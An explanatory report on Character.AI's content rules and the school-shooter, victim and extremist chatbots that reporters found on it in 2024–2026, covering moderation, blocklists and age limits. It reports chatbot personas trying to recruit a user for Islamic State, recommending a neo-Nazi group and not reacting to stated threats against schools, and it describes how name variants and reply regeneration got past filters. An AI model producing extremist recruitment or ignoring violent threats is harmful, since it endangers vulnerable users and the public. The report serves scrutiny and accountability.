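# Character.AI's rules on violent and extremist characters, and the school-shooter chatbots found on its platform

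## What Character.AI's rules forbid and whom they bind

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people talk with chatbot personas, which the company calls characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and the service opened to the public in September 2022. By late 2025 it had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a state lawsuit against the company. Its rules forbid users to promote violence, terrorism or extremism, but in December 2024 the technology news site Futurism found popular characters modelled on real school shooters and their victims. Whether those characters broke the rules, and who broke them, depends on how a character is created.

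### How a character works

A user makes a character by choosing a name, a picture and a description, according to a Welsh Government guide on the education site Hwb. The creator can also write a greeting, which opens each chat, and a longer definition of how the character should talk. Characters can be invented or can imitate film heroes, celebrities or private people. Once a character is public, other users can find it through keyword search or the site's recommendations and chat with it. Users must be at least 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the UK, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal information site that assessed the company's contract.

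From the greeting onwards, the character's side of the conversation is written by the company's language model, a program that produces text from patterns it learnt in training. The model works from the creator's description and whatever the user has typed. Creators can steer it only loosely. The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025), which concerns characters that pose as therapists, puts this strongly, saying that creators "do not control how the LLM functions" and can do little to determine its replies. The complaint is an advocacy group's filing, but its description fits the technology. The same profile can produce a harmless answer in one chat and an ugly one in the next, and the creator sees neither in advance.

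The creator writes the profile, the visitor writes the prompts, and the company's model generates nearly everything the character says to the visitor. A rule about what users may submit covers the profile and the prompts but does not clearly cover the model's replies.

### The wording and its dates

Character.AI's rules are in two documents. The Terms of Service are the contract between the company and its users. The Community Guidelines are shorter and plainer, and state what users may create and how the company punishes violations. The Terms incorporate the Guidelines, as Terms.Law notes, so a user who breaks the Guidelines also breaks the contract.

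In late 2024 the Terms banned "excessively violent" content and content "promoting terrorism or violent extremism". Futurism quoted both phrases in a December 2024 article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures. The terrorism phrase was in the Terms by January 2024, when a British official discussed it in print. The version dated 27 August 2025 also bars impersonation and the use of a real person's name, likeness or persona without permission, with an exception for parody and commentary.

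The Guidelines go further on violence. "Bold storytelling is encouraged", but users may not create content that "harms, intimidates, or endangers others", such as "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence". The same list includes terrorism, extremist ideologies, torture, gore and cruelty to animals. The current wording appears in *Prohibited Content*, a page from ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas captured the text on 11 May 2026 and found the same text again on 21 October 2026.

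It is not known when the word "depiction" first appeared in the Guidelines. The document existed by November 2024, when, according to Futurism, the company promised better detection of user inputs that violated it. But no archived copy from 2023 or 2024 has turned up, and ConductAtlas has recorded no change since it began tracking the document. It is therefore safer to judge the characters that Futurism found by the narrower wording of the 2024 Terms, because it would be unfair to hold their creators to a sentence that may not have existed yet.

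### Where fiction ends and promotion begins

The 2026 Guidelines clearly forbid a character that praises a real school shooter, because praise for a shooting promotes real-world violence whatever the shooter's motive. The 2024 Terms are less clear. Futurism's reporters wrote that school shooters would "seemingly" fall under terrorism and violent extremism, and they were right to hedge. Some school shooters had no political or religious cause, and even specialists struggle to classify such cases. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), a barrister who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, describes a 2021 attack at a Liverpool hospital. The police investigated it for two years before they concluded that the attacker most likely acted on a grievance about his asylum claim. Under the 2024 Terms, Character.AI could still have removed a character that praised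 a school shooter by reading "violent extremism" broadly or by calling the chats excessively violent, though a creator could have disputed either reading.

A character might lead the user through a real shooting without taking sides, much as a documentary would. The 2024 Terms prohibit this only if the result is "excessively violent", and they set no threshold for that. The word "depiction" in the 2026 Guidelines does cover it, but also covers much else, including a Napoleon who describes one of his battles and a survivor character that a teacher made for a history lesson. Read strictly, the clause treats every depiction of real violence as harmful, and the site can hardly host a historical general. A more lenient reading is possible because the clause prohibits content that harms or endangers others and then lists violent content as an example. Only harmful depictions would then be prohibited,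 but a moderator would have to decide case by case whether a re-enactment hurts anyone.

An invented shooting is less likely to break the rules in either document. It does not promote terrorism, it is not "real-world" violence, and the Guidelines encourage bold storytelling. A very graphic version could still break the rules, because the 2024 limit on excessive violence applied to fiction too, and it is unclear whether "real-world" in the 2026 sentence describes "gore" as well as the violence.

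The rules are hardest to apply to a character that presents a real killer, under their real name, as the user's friend or sibling in a scene where nobody gets hurt. Futurism found several characters like this. They glorify the killer without depicting or recommending violence. The 2026 Guidelines prohibit the "promotion, glorification, or encouragement" of self-harm, eating disorders and suicide, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes in full, but the violence clause covers only "promotion or depiction". A moderator could interpret "promotion" broadly enough to include a flattering portrait, and probably should, but a creator who compared the two clauses could reasonably argue that the drafters left glorification of violence out.

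The impersonation rule in the Terms may help here, because it applies to the use of a real name and face regardless of the story. It is also the closest fit for a character based on a victim, since the violence clause does not mention victims. But the rule is meant to protect a person's identity, and a creator could argue that the character falls under the exception for parody and commentary.

A moderator also cannot rely on the creator's intent, because a profile rarely reveals it. Kye Allen, a researcher on far-right extremism, tried several extremist personas on the site for *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, an article published in December 2025 (Allen, 2025). One persona, whose username was an altered spelling of a mass murderer's name, answered with nonsense about being a camera from the future. Another, modelled on a fascist philosopher, recommended an Australian National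 Socialist group as a good place to begin. Allen had no evidence that a genuine extremist had created the philosopher persona. A moderator who judged the two by name alone would probably have removed the first, which was harmless, before the second.

JanitorAI, a rival site, has a rule that settles many of these cases in advance. *Real Life Tragedies*, last updated on 18 June 2026, treats real tragedies as a category of their own and forbids users to make bots that "reenact, romanticize, parody, or trivialize" them. It forbids characters based on real criminals or real victims, even as satire, and bans true crime altogether. Users may still invent violence as long as it does not recreate an identifiable event. The rule therefore excludes praise, neutral re-enactment and recasting a killer as a friend, but allows an invented shooting. It also excludes serious documentary characters, even though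 its opening lines distinguish critical exploration from celebration. Some cases still require judgement. JanitorAI permits Napoleon and bans battlefield scenes from the Second World War, but assesses other scenarios from that war one at a time. The rule's detail is not evidence that the site enforces it.

### Hall's test and the company's reply

Hall had tried Character.AI himself around the start of 2024, in one of the earlier public tests of its rules on extremism. He posed as an ordinary member of the public, chatted with several characters and described the results in the Telegraph. Pearson (2024), in *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*, reported that one character, whose profile presented it as a senior leader of Islamic State, tried to recruit him. It professed "total dedication and devotion" to the group, according to the BBC's *Urgent need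 for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*. Hall then made his own character, an Osama bin Laden with "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism. Any automatic checks the site ran at the time did not stop him from making it, though it stayed up only briefly.

Hall's experiment was a handful of conversations in a newspaper article, so it can't show how common such characters were. He suspected that people had made the ones he met for shock value, as experiments and possibly as satire. He showed that the model would play a recruiter, but not that it had ever recruited anyone.

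Hall pointed out that the Terms' ban on promoting terrorism and violent extremism covered only "the submission by human users" of such material, not what the bots generate. Character.AI answered that "hate speech and extremism are both forbidden by our Terms of Service" and that its products should never produce replies that encourage users to harm others. A longer version of the statement, in DailyAI's *New laws required for AI-related terrorism, says UK government advisor* (2024), adds that the company tries to train its models to give safe responses and avoid ones that violate its Terms. The company also told the BBC that users could flag violations and that it would act promptly on flags.

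Hall is right about the contract. The Terms bind the people who accept them, and a language model does not agree to terms or hold an account that could be closed. In Hall's own chat, the character's creator had supplied a short profile, and the company's model wrote the recruitment pitch. A profile that introduces a character as a senior leader of Islamic State does not necessarily promote terrorism. The worst text in the exchange therefore quite possibly broke no user rule.

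The company also has a point, because users submit a character's name and profile. A rule about submissions can therefore give it grounds to remove a character, and the model then no longer has that part to play. Training, unlike a contract, also shapes the model's replies. But "should never" and "seek to" describe a training goal rather than an obligation, and Hall had just published an example of the company missing that goal.

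Later versions of the Terms have not closed the gap. In the August 2025 version, as Terms.Law quotes it, the user owns the character and the text it generates, as between user and company, while the company takes a perpetual licence to use both for any purpose. A creator thus owns sentences that the company's model wrote and that the creator may never have seen. After Futurism's findings, the company told Forbes, in an article that the AI Incident Database keeps, that the users who created the characters had violated its Terms. The 2026 Guidelines still treat a breach as the user's, but they are slightly broader. They cover "creating and interacting with content", so a visitor who coaxes extremist replies out of a character may now be in breach as well.

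British terrorism law places few limits on what chatbots say. Hall explains in his 2025 report to Parliament that a chatbot cannot commit an offence. The offences of encouraging terrorism and inviting support for a banned group do not apply to a private chat with one, because nothing is published to another person, although a user who prepares an attack or obtains instructions for one can still commit a crime. The chatbot's creator is also hard to prosecute, because they do not know precisely what it will generate. Hall was nonetheless cautious about new legislation, since he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist recruitment and saw little evidence of an existing problem that needed a new law. If Parliament did act, he preferred an offence of making programs specifically designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. He also thought it too early to tell what the Online Safety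 Act, Britain's 2023 law on internet platforms, would achieve. Preventing conversations like the one he had with the Islamic State character therefore depends a good deal on the company's own rules and its willingness to apply them.

### Penalties and prior checks

The Guidelines allow Character.AI to remove content, issue warnings and suspend accounts, and in serious cases to ban users permanently or report them to law enforcement. The penalty clause of the Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation and Account Termination*, also lets the company make content less visible and decide at its "sole discretion" whether a violation has occurred. An automated summary by ConductAtlas also lists a 24-hour suspension of chat after a conversation that violates the Guidelines. Nearly all of these measures are optional, and the penalty clauses do not require the company to remove a character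 or set a deadline for removing one.

Under another clause of the Terms, users acknowledge that "we do not pre-screen content" and that AI chats are inherently unpredictable, and they accept the risk of relying on them, according to ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer* from March 2026. ConductAtlas later withdrew the Terms clauses it had published because it could not find the quoted text in its stored copies. Terms.Law independently reports the passage about unpredictable chats and the user's risk, and also that the company can close accounts without notice. It does not mention pre-screening, so the exact wording of that part is less certain than the rest.

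If the clause stands as quoted, it allows the company to rely on reactive moderation, which means removing content after a user, reporter or official points it out. The flagging system the company described to the BBC in 2024 worked that way. The clause does not prevent proactive moderation, which means looking for forbidden content before anyone complains, and ConductAtlas reports that the Guidelines describe automated tools, human review and filters in the model itself. But users have no contractual assurance that a person or program has checked a character before they can chat with it.

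## What reporters found in December 2024

Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024), which the AI Incident Database dates to 17 December 2024, describes what a young user could find on the site. The reporters opened a test account registered to a 14-year-old, looked for characters connected with school shootings and chatted with them. In some chats they typed that they wanted to attack a school, to see whether the site would react. They then emailed the company several examples and asked for comment. The company did not reply but removed the examples.

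The article does not give the search terms, the total number of characters or the dates of the chats, so another team could not repeat the test exactly. The main finding is still reliable, because the company did not dispute it in its statement for Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025).

### Killers, victims and re-enactments

Many of the characters imitated real attackers, including the perpetrators of the shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut and Kerch Polytechnic College in Crimea, and of the 2014 killings in Isla Vista, California. One popular creator had published more than 20 characters, nearly all modelled on young murderers. Five of them played the Sandy Hook attacker, who killed 20 children and six adults, and the most used had over 27,000 chats. The creator cast the killers as the user's siblings,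 online friends or "besties". One profile put the Sandy Hook attacker in an arcade, playing a dancing game, and another made the user his babysitter.

Characters based on the two Columbine attackers often had a comforting role. One profile advertised "empathetic support for mental health struggles", including help with anger and schizophrenia. Another described a "caring and gentle" romantic partner.

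The 2024 ban on promoting violent extremism applies most clearly to the character based on the Isla Vista killer. He wanted to punish women, and he is now a hero to some in incel culture, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. The character's profile praised him in words that echoed his manifesto. For the friendlier Sandy Hook and Columbine characters, the ban on impersonation applies more clearly, because the profiles often carried the killers' full names and pictures, as Futurism noted in a March 2026 follow-up.

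The reporters also found characters imitating pupils murdered at Sandy Hook, Columbine, Robb Elementary School in Texas and a school in Belgrade. Futurism withheld all the victims' names. The profiles frequently gave a child's full name, photograph and biographical details. Some presented the child as a ghost or an angel, and some of the characters would tell users where they had died and how old they had been. Others cast the user as the child's friend, teacher, parent or love interest. The character based on the youngest victim, who was six years old, had nearly 16,000 chats.

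Of the three kinds, these characters break the rules most clearly. The ban on impersonation covers them, and the exception for parody in the later Terms could hardly cover a dead six-year-old presented as an angel. The company also had reason to expect them, because in August 2024 the family of a murdered 18-year-old had discovered a character in her likeness, and Character.AI had removed it and apologised. Yet four months later, Futurism saw no sign that the company had acted against characters of children killed in well-known massacres. These characters also hurt bereaved families directly, whether or not anyone who chats with them later becomes violent.

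The remaining characters put the user inside a school shooting. In one, the user hid with a frightened friend while footsteps came down the corridor. Others were more graphic, describing weapons and injuries to classmates. Some re-enacted the real attacks at Sandy Hook, Uvalde, Columbine and Belgrade under vague titles such as "Texas School" or "Connecticut School", and named real victims once the user joined the chat. The graphic scenes probably broke the 2024 ban on "excessively violent" content. It is doubtful that the hiding scene did, because it is frightening without showing an injury, as is plenty of published fiction. The impersonation argument is weaker here than for the characters of victims, because the user is not talking to the children named in the scene.

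### What happened at each safeguard

Character.AI had said in October 2024 that it checked new characters. Its statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, described "proactive detection and moderation" with the help of blocklists, which are lists of names or phrases that automatically stop or flag a character. Such a list should obviously include the full names of notorious school shooters, yet many creators had used those names openly. Perhaps the list lacked them, or it applied only to new characters and these were older. Futurism does not give their creation dates. A title like "Texas School" would get past most lists of names, but a list that also covered the opening message should have caught the victims' names there.

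Later research suggests that the check on new characters remained patchy. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, confirmed that a basic keyword filter blocked slurs and profanity when users made characters. But they also came across a character described as a "pedophile", which was still on the site several months after they reported it to the company.

The reporters could open every shooter character they found from the 14-year-old's account, so neither search nor any age restriction kept these characters out of a child's reach. Character.AI relied on users to report their own age, a spokesperson told CBS News for *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. The usual weakness of such a system is that children lie, but the test account was registered to a minor. The company therefore had the information it needed to restrict the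 account but did not use it to block these characters.

On 12 December, five days before Futurism published, the company announced a separate language model for teenagers. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company had developed it over the previous month. It is unclear whether the reporters' chats took place before or after the switch. The company told CBS News that the new model was "more conservative", particularly about romantic content. That might have made some of the killer chatbots less flirtatious, but changing the model would not by itself hide their profiles or remove a murdered child's photograph.

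The homepage then began recommending more school shooters to the test account. One was a Columbine attacker with over 157,400 chats, whose profile mentioned the massacre and listed his weapons. This is worse than failing to block a search, because the site was recommending these characters to a child who had not asked for them by name. The recommendations probably reflected the characters that the reporters had already opened, though Futurism does not say so. If so, the finding applies to teenagers who have shown some interest in school shooters, not to every 14-year-old, but those teenagers are also the ones for whom such recommendations are most worrying.

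The site also failed to flag the reporters' own messages, which said explicitly that they wanted to kill classmates and shoot up a school. The article does not report how the characters answered, so some of them may have discouraged the idea. TechRadar and CBS News both describe a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they mentioned suicide or self-harm, but neither mentions an equivalent for threats against other people. Character.AI did announce on 12 December that it would end the conversations of users whose messages broke its rules, a measure that could reasonably apply to threats like these.

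### How many chats, and how many people

Because the reporters went looking for bad cases, their article shows that the characters existed and that many chats took place, but not what share of the site they made up. *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, gives a better idea of that share. Graphika searched Character.AI and four similar sites for characters that were active as of 31 January 2025. It found at most 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on each site, a category that included mass shooters, among tens or even hundreds of thousands of user-made ones. The true number was probably higher, because Graphika relied on search terms and notes that creators use alternative spellings to evade moderators. It also counted after Character.AI had removed the characters that Futurism pointed out. Even so, such characters were evidently a very small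 part of what these sites hosted.

Futurism's "chats" are probably the interaction counts that Character.AI displays for each character. Kieserman and colleagues define these as the total message exchanges across all users. If so, one user who exchanges 1,000 messages with a character adds as much to the count as 100 users who exchange ten each, and a few hundred people or fewer could have produced 27,000 chats.

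These characters were used much more than the typical character on the site, but much less than the most popular ones. Kieserman and colleagues collected data on 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025 and found a median of 733 interactions. The most used Sandy Hook character had roughly 37 times as many, and the Columbine character on the homepage had over 200 times as many. Among the 1,468 most popular characters in English, the median was nearly 29 million. These comparisons are rough because the counts come from different months.

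Futurism reported that the creator with more than 20 characters had "personally logged 244,500 chats", citing the creator's profile. *Character.ai Lets Users Role Play With Chatbots Based on School Shooters*, a Gizmodo article based on Futurism's, attributes more than 200,000 chats to the creator's characters. Gizmodo's reading seems more likely, because several of the characters had tens of thousands of chats each, whereas one person would have needed about 300 chats a day since the service opened to the public to reach that total. The difference has little effect on the other findings.

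### The claim of an educational purpose

The same creator wrote on their profile that the characters were "for educational and historical purposes". Futurism's reporters saw nothing educational in chatbots that portrayed a mass murderer playing a dancing game or needing a babysitter, and they concluded that the characters expressed "a morbid and often celebratory fascination" with the killers.

Judging by the profiles, Futurism is right. A history lesson about Sandy Hook would have to deal with the shooting, and these profiles replaced it with a friendship. The reporters did not interview the creator, so the creator's motives are unknown. Even if they were sincere, the defence fails, because a moderator has to judge what other users will encounter, in this case a likeable companion with a mass murderer's name.

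The Forbes article gives a reason to doubt that a more serious character would do better. Its author, a digital forensics expert, worked on the cases of two mass shooters and examined their private messages, internet histories and deleted files, which mental health experts then used to understand the men. The author argues that a chatbot has nothing comparable to draw on, so it can mimic a killer's language but cannot reveal how the killer thought. A character could still have some educational use, such as reciting the established facts of a case. But the format appeals to users because they can ask the killer anything, and the model would have to invent answers to most questions.

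### Whether such characters lead to violence

Futurism asked Peter Langman, a psychologist who specialises in school shootings and manages a research database on mass shootings, about the potential for harm. Langman did not think a chatbot would cause someone to commit an attack, and pointed out that violent games and films are not widely believed to be a root cause of mass murder either. But Langman was concerned that for a person already "on the path of violence", a chatbot "may lower the threshold, or remove some barriers". Open encouragement could do this, and so could indifference, which the person might take as "tacit permission".

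This is Langman's expert judgement, and Futurism cites no study of chatbot users to support it. It still explains why the unflagged threats matter more than the size of any character's audience. Most people who chat with a character based on a Columbine attacker are presumably not planning an attack, but someone who types that they want to shoot up a school may be. When the reporters typed such threats, they encountered the lack of reaction that Langman considered dangerous.

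Langman also worried about the hours absorbed users spend away from friends, sport and dates. That is a reasonable concern about a teenager who is always on the site, but it applies equally to teenagers who chat with nonviolent characters.

A year later, Allen (2025) warned in *You Talkin' to Me?* against treating murderer-themed chatbots as a major cause of violence. Allen attributes much of their use to curiosity and to "dark fandom", a fascination with killers that long predates AI and has led some women to send love letters to imprisoned murderers. Allen sees "no reason to believe" that chatting with such characters generally leads to violence. Research on violent video games has not found that they make the average player more violent, and Allen suggests that the same may be true of chatbots. This is only an analogy, and Allen also describes ways in which chatbots differ from games.

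Other research supports the account of fandom. Graphika found that true-crime fans, who had formed an online community long before language models became popular, had begun using chatbots as another way to enjoy their shared interest, including through romantic role-play with killers. Romance with a menacing man is also common on Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues found that many of the intimate characters they studied were young men with power over the user, often in violent scenarios. A killer recast as a boyfriend clearly fits this popular genre, although the study analysed only what creators wrote, not the conversations that followed.

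Allen expects harm in rare cases, mainly among people with severe mental health problems. Of the many people who have watched *Taxi Driver*, one became obsessed with its young actress and shot President Reagan to impress her. The film was the same for every viewer, but a chatbot adapts to its user and tends to agree with them, so it can repeatedly seem to confirm an unstable user's delusion. Allen concludes that radicalisation by chatbot, though "exceedingly rare", is far more likely than violence inspired by a film. Allen gives no figures for this, and they would be hard to produce, but the mechanism is plausible. Langman similarly expects the danger to be concentrated in a few people who were already vulnerable.

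Admiration for killers can accompany a real plan to attack, however. *Explainer True Crime Community* (2026), by the American research organisation CNA, describes two school attackers in 2025 who revered earlier ones. One used a previous attacker's photograph as a profile picture and wrote that person's name on the weapon. The other wrote in a journal about joining a "family" of past attackers. These cases do not show how often admiration accompanies a plan, because the many fans who never hurt anyone leave no such record. Neither case involves chatbots.

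The most direct evidence about shooter characters is a remark by Matt Kriner, head of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism. According to Allen, Kriner said that would-be attackers had already recreated the Columbine shooters as chatbots and talked to them. But Allen gives no names, dates or platform, and does not establish whether the conversations encouraged these people or merely reflected existing plans.

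Several attacks have since been linked to AI. An analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses cases from 2025 and 2026, including a school stabbing in Finland and a school shooting in British Columbia. It covers general-purpose chatbots, the kind people use for homework and email. The cases make it more plausible that a chatbot could contribute to an attack, but they are not evidence that a character modelled on a killer is more dangerous than a general-purpose chatbot.

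## What the company removed and what it promised

Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, sent Character.AI examples of killer chatbots before Futurism did. In October 2024 it counted at least 16 characters of the Sandy Hook attacker and 20 of the Uvalde attacker, several of which put users inside the schools on the day of the shootings. According to its article *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators*, the company took down the Sandy Hook simulations and various other characters after the site's inquiry and story. The company said it moderated characters "both proactively and in response to user reports". Two months later, one creator's profile alone had five characters of the Sandy Hook attacker. Either the company had overlooked them in October or users had made new ones since.

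### The December removals and the January statement

In December, Futurism emailed the company about three of those five characters and a few others from elsewhere on the site, and the company deactivated the three. When Futurism published its story, the other two were still online, as were the creator's account and many other characters of real killers. All five had appeared on the same public profile, so a moderator who opened it would have seen the other two. The company seems to have reviewed only the examples in the email.

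The rules allowed the company to suspend the creator, and it had used that power before. Gazetteer SF, citing the news outlet Decrypt, reports that the company suspended the user who had made a character of a murdered 18-year-old. The victim's family brought that case to light, which may explain the firmer response. But a creator with more than 20 characters, nearly all of them young murderers, surely deserved suspension at least as much.

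The company also evidently had the technical means to find and delete a whole group of related characters. In late 2024 it deleted large numbers of characters, some with millions of chats, from Harry Potter, Game of Thrones and other Warner Bros. Discovery franchises. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back* that the company cited copyright law but did not say whether the studio had asked for the deletions. Copyright does give a website a strong financial reason to be thorough, because a US site that ignores valid notices can become liable for damages.

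In January 2025, the company told Forbes that the characters "referenced in the Futurism piece" had violated its Terms of Service and that it had removed them. It did not say which clause they had violated. The company evidently read its rules broadly enough to cover the doubtful cases, such as the killer recast as a friendly sibling.

Taken literally, the statement also covers the two Sandy Hook characters still online in December, so the company may have removed more characters after the story appeared. But it gave no number of characters or accounts, and Futurism reported in February that many such characters were still active.

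The rest of the statement said that users created "hundreds of thousands" of characters every day and that staff moderated them proactively and in response to reports, using "industry-standard blocklists and custom blocklists that we regularly expand". The company had already made this promise in almost the same words when discussing the Warner Bros. deletions. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* traces that wording to a company blog post about an update to its terms.

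Software must do most of this work. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked Character.AI about its staffing and published the answer in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. As of 30 September 2025, the company had 37 people responsible for trust and safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. If users create even 200,000 characters a day, that is 12,500 a day for each moderator.

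### How a blocklist works and what it misses

When a user submits a character, a program can check its name, and perhaps its description and greeting, against a blocklist. Industry-standard lists usually contain terms that many sites want to block, such as slurs. The names of school shooters would go on a custom list, which contains terms the company adds itself.

Character.AI has not published its lists or explained how it matches names, but the Warner Bros. deletions suggest that its matching misses some variants. Dupré found that characters called "Sirius Black" had largely disappeared while "Sirius Orion Black" still worked, and that "Severus Snape" had mostly gone while "Husband Snape" remained. A program that searches for an exact phrase would miss these variants. Some users avoided the name altogether and called Harry Potter "the boy who lived".

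Characters based on killers can get past the company's blocklist in the same ways. Many of the Columbine characters used the attackers' old online usernames, and the re-enactments had titles such as "Texas School". The company could add the usernames to its list, but it can hardly ban the words "Texas" and "school". Blocking surnames rather than full names would catch more variants, but it would also block every harmless character with the same surname.

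The company sometimes seems not to have blocked even an obvious surname. It removed characters based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein after an inquiry from Gazetteer SF in October 2024. A year later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one called "Bestie Epstein" with more than 3,000 conversations, Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

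A list of words also cannot identify a photograph. In 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a message that tells a creator to choose a different image because the current one violates the safety policy, so Character.AI does check pictures in some way, but it is unclear what the check looks for. The company told eSafety that it used PhotoDNA, which compares uploaded images with known images of child abuse. A similar comparison could identify the few widely published photographs of a notorious killer, but a new drawing or an AI-generated likeness would probably get past it.

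A check that runs only when a character is created also misses existing characters, unless the company applies the new list to them too. In late 2024, Futurism found that the company had apparently cracked down on the word "suicide" in profiles, but reporters could still open some suicide-themed characters they had talked to before and start new chats with them.

Filters on the model's replies can limit the damage when a name gets through. Gazetteer SF found no character under Adolf Hitler's plain name, but found one whose username added a neo-Nazi number code. The site suppressed almost everything that character said. The same filter was weaker with a character that simulated a sex party, because the reporter could generate a new reply with a single click after one was blocked.

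A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort content, could check the whole profile instead of searching for particular words. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, which tested 16 such platforms with 5,000 questions, found that a character's safety correlated strongly with features such as its personality. The profile can therefore help identify risky characters even when the name is innocuous. But classifiers also make mistakes, and on a site this large even a small error rate produces many.

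### What the volume can and cannot explain

Suppose users create 300,000 characters a day, 30 of them forbidden, and a filter catches 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are assumptions, though the first fits the company's figure of "hundreds of thousands".

The filter catches 27 forbidden characters and misses three. It also flags about 300 of the 299,970 permitted ones. Moderators therefore receive about 327 profiles, of which only one in 12 breaks the rules. A team of 16 would each review roughly 20 profiles, which is manageable. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of permitted characters instead, the total would rise to about 3,000, or nearly 190 each, on top of user reports.

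The three misses a day add up to almost 1,100 forbidden characters a year. A reporter who searches for them will find some even if the company has a good filter and diligent staff, so finding a few is weak evidence of neglect.

Nobody outside the company can replace the assumed 90% with a real figure. eSafety asked Character.AI for the error rates of its safety tools, and the company answered that its methods did not translate into such a metric. It said that it measured precision and recall, among other things. Recall is the share of forbidden items that a filter catches (90% in the example), and precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden (about 8%). eSafety's published findings include no values for either. The regulator also asked about sexual material and self-harm rather than violence, and did not verify the answers.

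The number of characters is a much weaker excuse for missing those that carried a killer's full name. A good filter might miss vague titles and new nicknames, but it should catch names that were widely reported. A computer can compare 300,000 names with a list of a few hundred in seconds, and can use the same list to search the characters already on the site. The list is not hard to compile, since researchers such as Langman already keep databases of mass shootings. Some innocent people share a killer's full name, but a moderator could usually clear them with a glance at the profile.

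The company could also have reviewed characters as they became popular. Few characters attract tens of thousands of chats, so even a small team could check the ones that do. The most used Sandy Hook character would have been checked long before it reached 27,000 chats.

Most importantly, Gazetteer SF had warned the company about the school-shooter chatbots in October 2024 and given it the names. The obvious next step would have been to add those names to a custom blocklist and search the site for them. By December, the company had either not done this or not done it properly.

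### Filters for minors and an email to a 14-year-old

The separate model for teenagers did not control which characters they could find. In its January statement to Forbes, the company said it would filter the characters available to minors and narrow their access to sensitive topics such as crime and violence.

Some filtering did take effect. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that Futurism tested accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 in early 2025. None could open characters based on well-known business leaders, singers or heroes from popular films. An adult account could open all of them. The test did not include killers, but a filter that hides characters of real people from minors should also hide school shooters.

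Character.AI did not hide all of the school-shooter characters. On 3 February 2025, Futurism reported in *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* that the platform had emailed the outlet's 14-year-old test user an invitation to chat with a character based on a recent school shooting in Serbia. The platform was also still recommending other such characters to underage users. After the reporters asked about the character in the email, the company deactivated it but left related profiles online, much as it had done in December.

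As with the homepage recommendations in December, the company's own system had picked the character, probably based on the account's history. A single email doesn't show how many real teenagers received something similar. But the company had promised weeks earlier to narrow minors' access to violence, and it should have started with its own recommendations.

By the middle of 2025 the company was describing more protections for users under 18. It told eSafety about a narrower set of characters, stricter filters on harmful topics, tools for parents and a notification after an hour on the service. These protections depended on the age users gave. eSafety concluded that none of the four services it questioned, including Character.AI, had robust age checks between July and September 2025, so children could still reach the parts meant for adults.

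### The end of open-ended chats for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. The company also announced a new system for checking ages, which its earlier measures had lacked.

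Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, called this one of the most restrictive age policies on any AI chatbot platform. The company had plenty of reasons to act, since several families were suing it and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how its chatbots and those of six other companies affected children. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter. It also mentioned a concern that better filters would not resolve, about how open-ended chat itself might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

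SiliconANGLE estimated that the change would affect about 10% of the site's 20 million users, or two million people. The true number of minors may be higher. Earlier in the year, Dupré had described the users as largely minors, without giving a figure, and a count based on stated ages would miss children who register as adults.

The effect therefore depends on the age checks, which critics doubted from the start. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the decision a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy. The first parent to sue the company called the age-verification plan "meaningless without transparency" in a statement to Bloomberg Government (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). The change may also have come later in Australia, where eSafety dates both the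 age checks and the end of under-18 chats to early 2026.

If the checks work, the policy addresses much of what Futurism found in December 2024. A 14-year-old could no longer talk to a chatbot playing a Columbine attacker who offers comfort, or type a threat against classmates without the site reacting. That would be a bigger improvement than any of the filters achieved.

But the policy restricts who may talk to a character and leaves the character on the site. Adults can still open it, and so can teenagers who pass for adults. The Isla Vista killer was 22, so an age limit of 18 would not have kept him out, and Langman's concern about people already on a path to violence applies to adults as well. The limit also does not help the parents of a murdered child whose name and photograph a stranger has put on a profile. To help them, the company still has to find and delete the character, and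 in March 2026 reporters again found killers on the site under their real names.

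## What later checks found in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, reporters and researchers looked into whether Character.AI hosted forbidden characters and whether its characters encouraged violence. Finding a killer's name on the site does not show how that character would answer a would-be attacker, since a forbidden character can give harmless answers. A test of replies does not show how many characters are based on killers, since a character that breaks no rule can also encourage a user to hurt someone.

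### Dictators who were easy to find again

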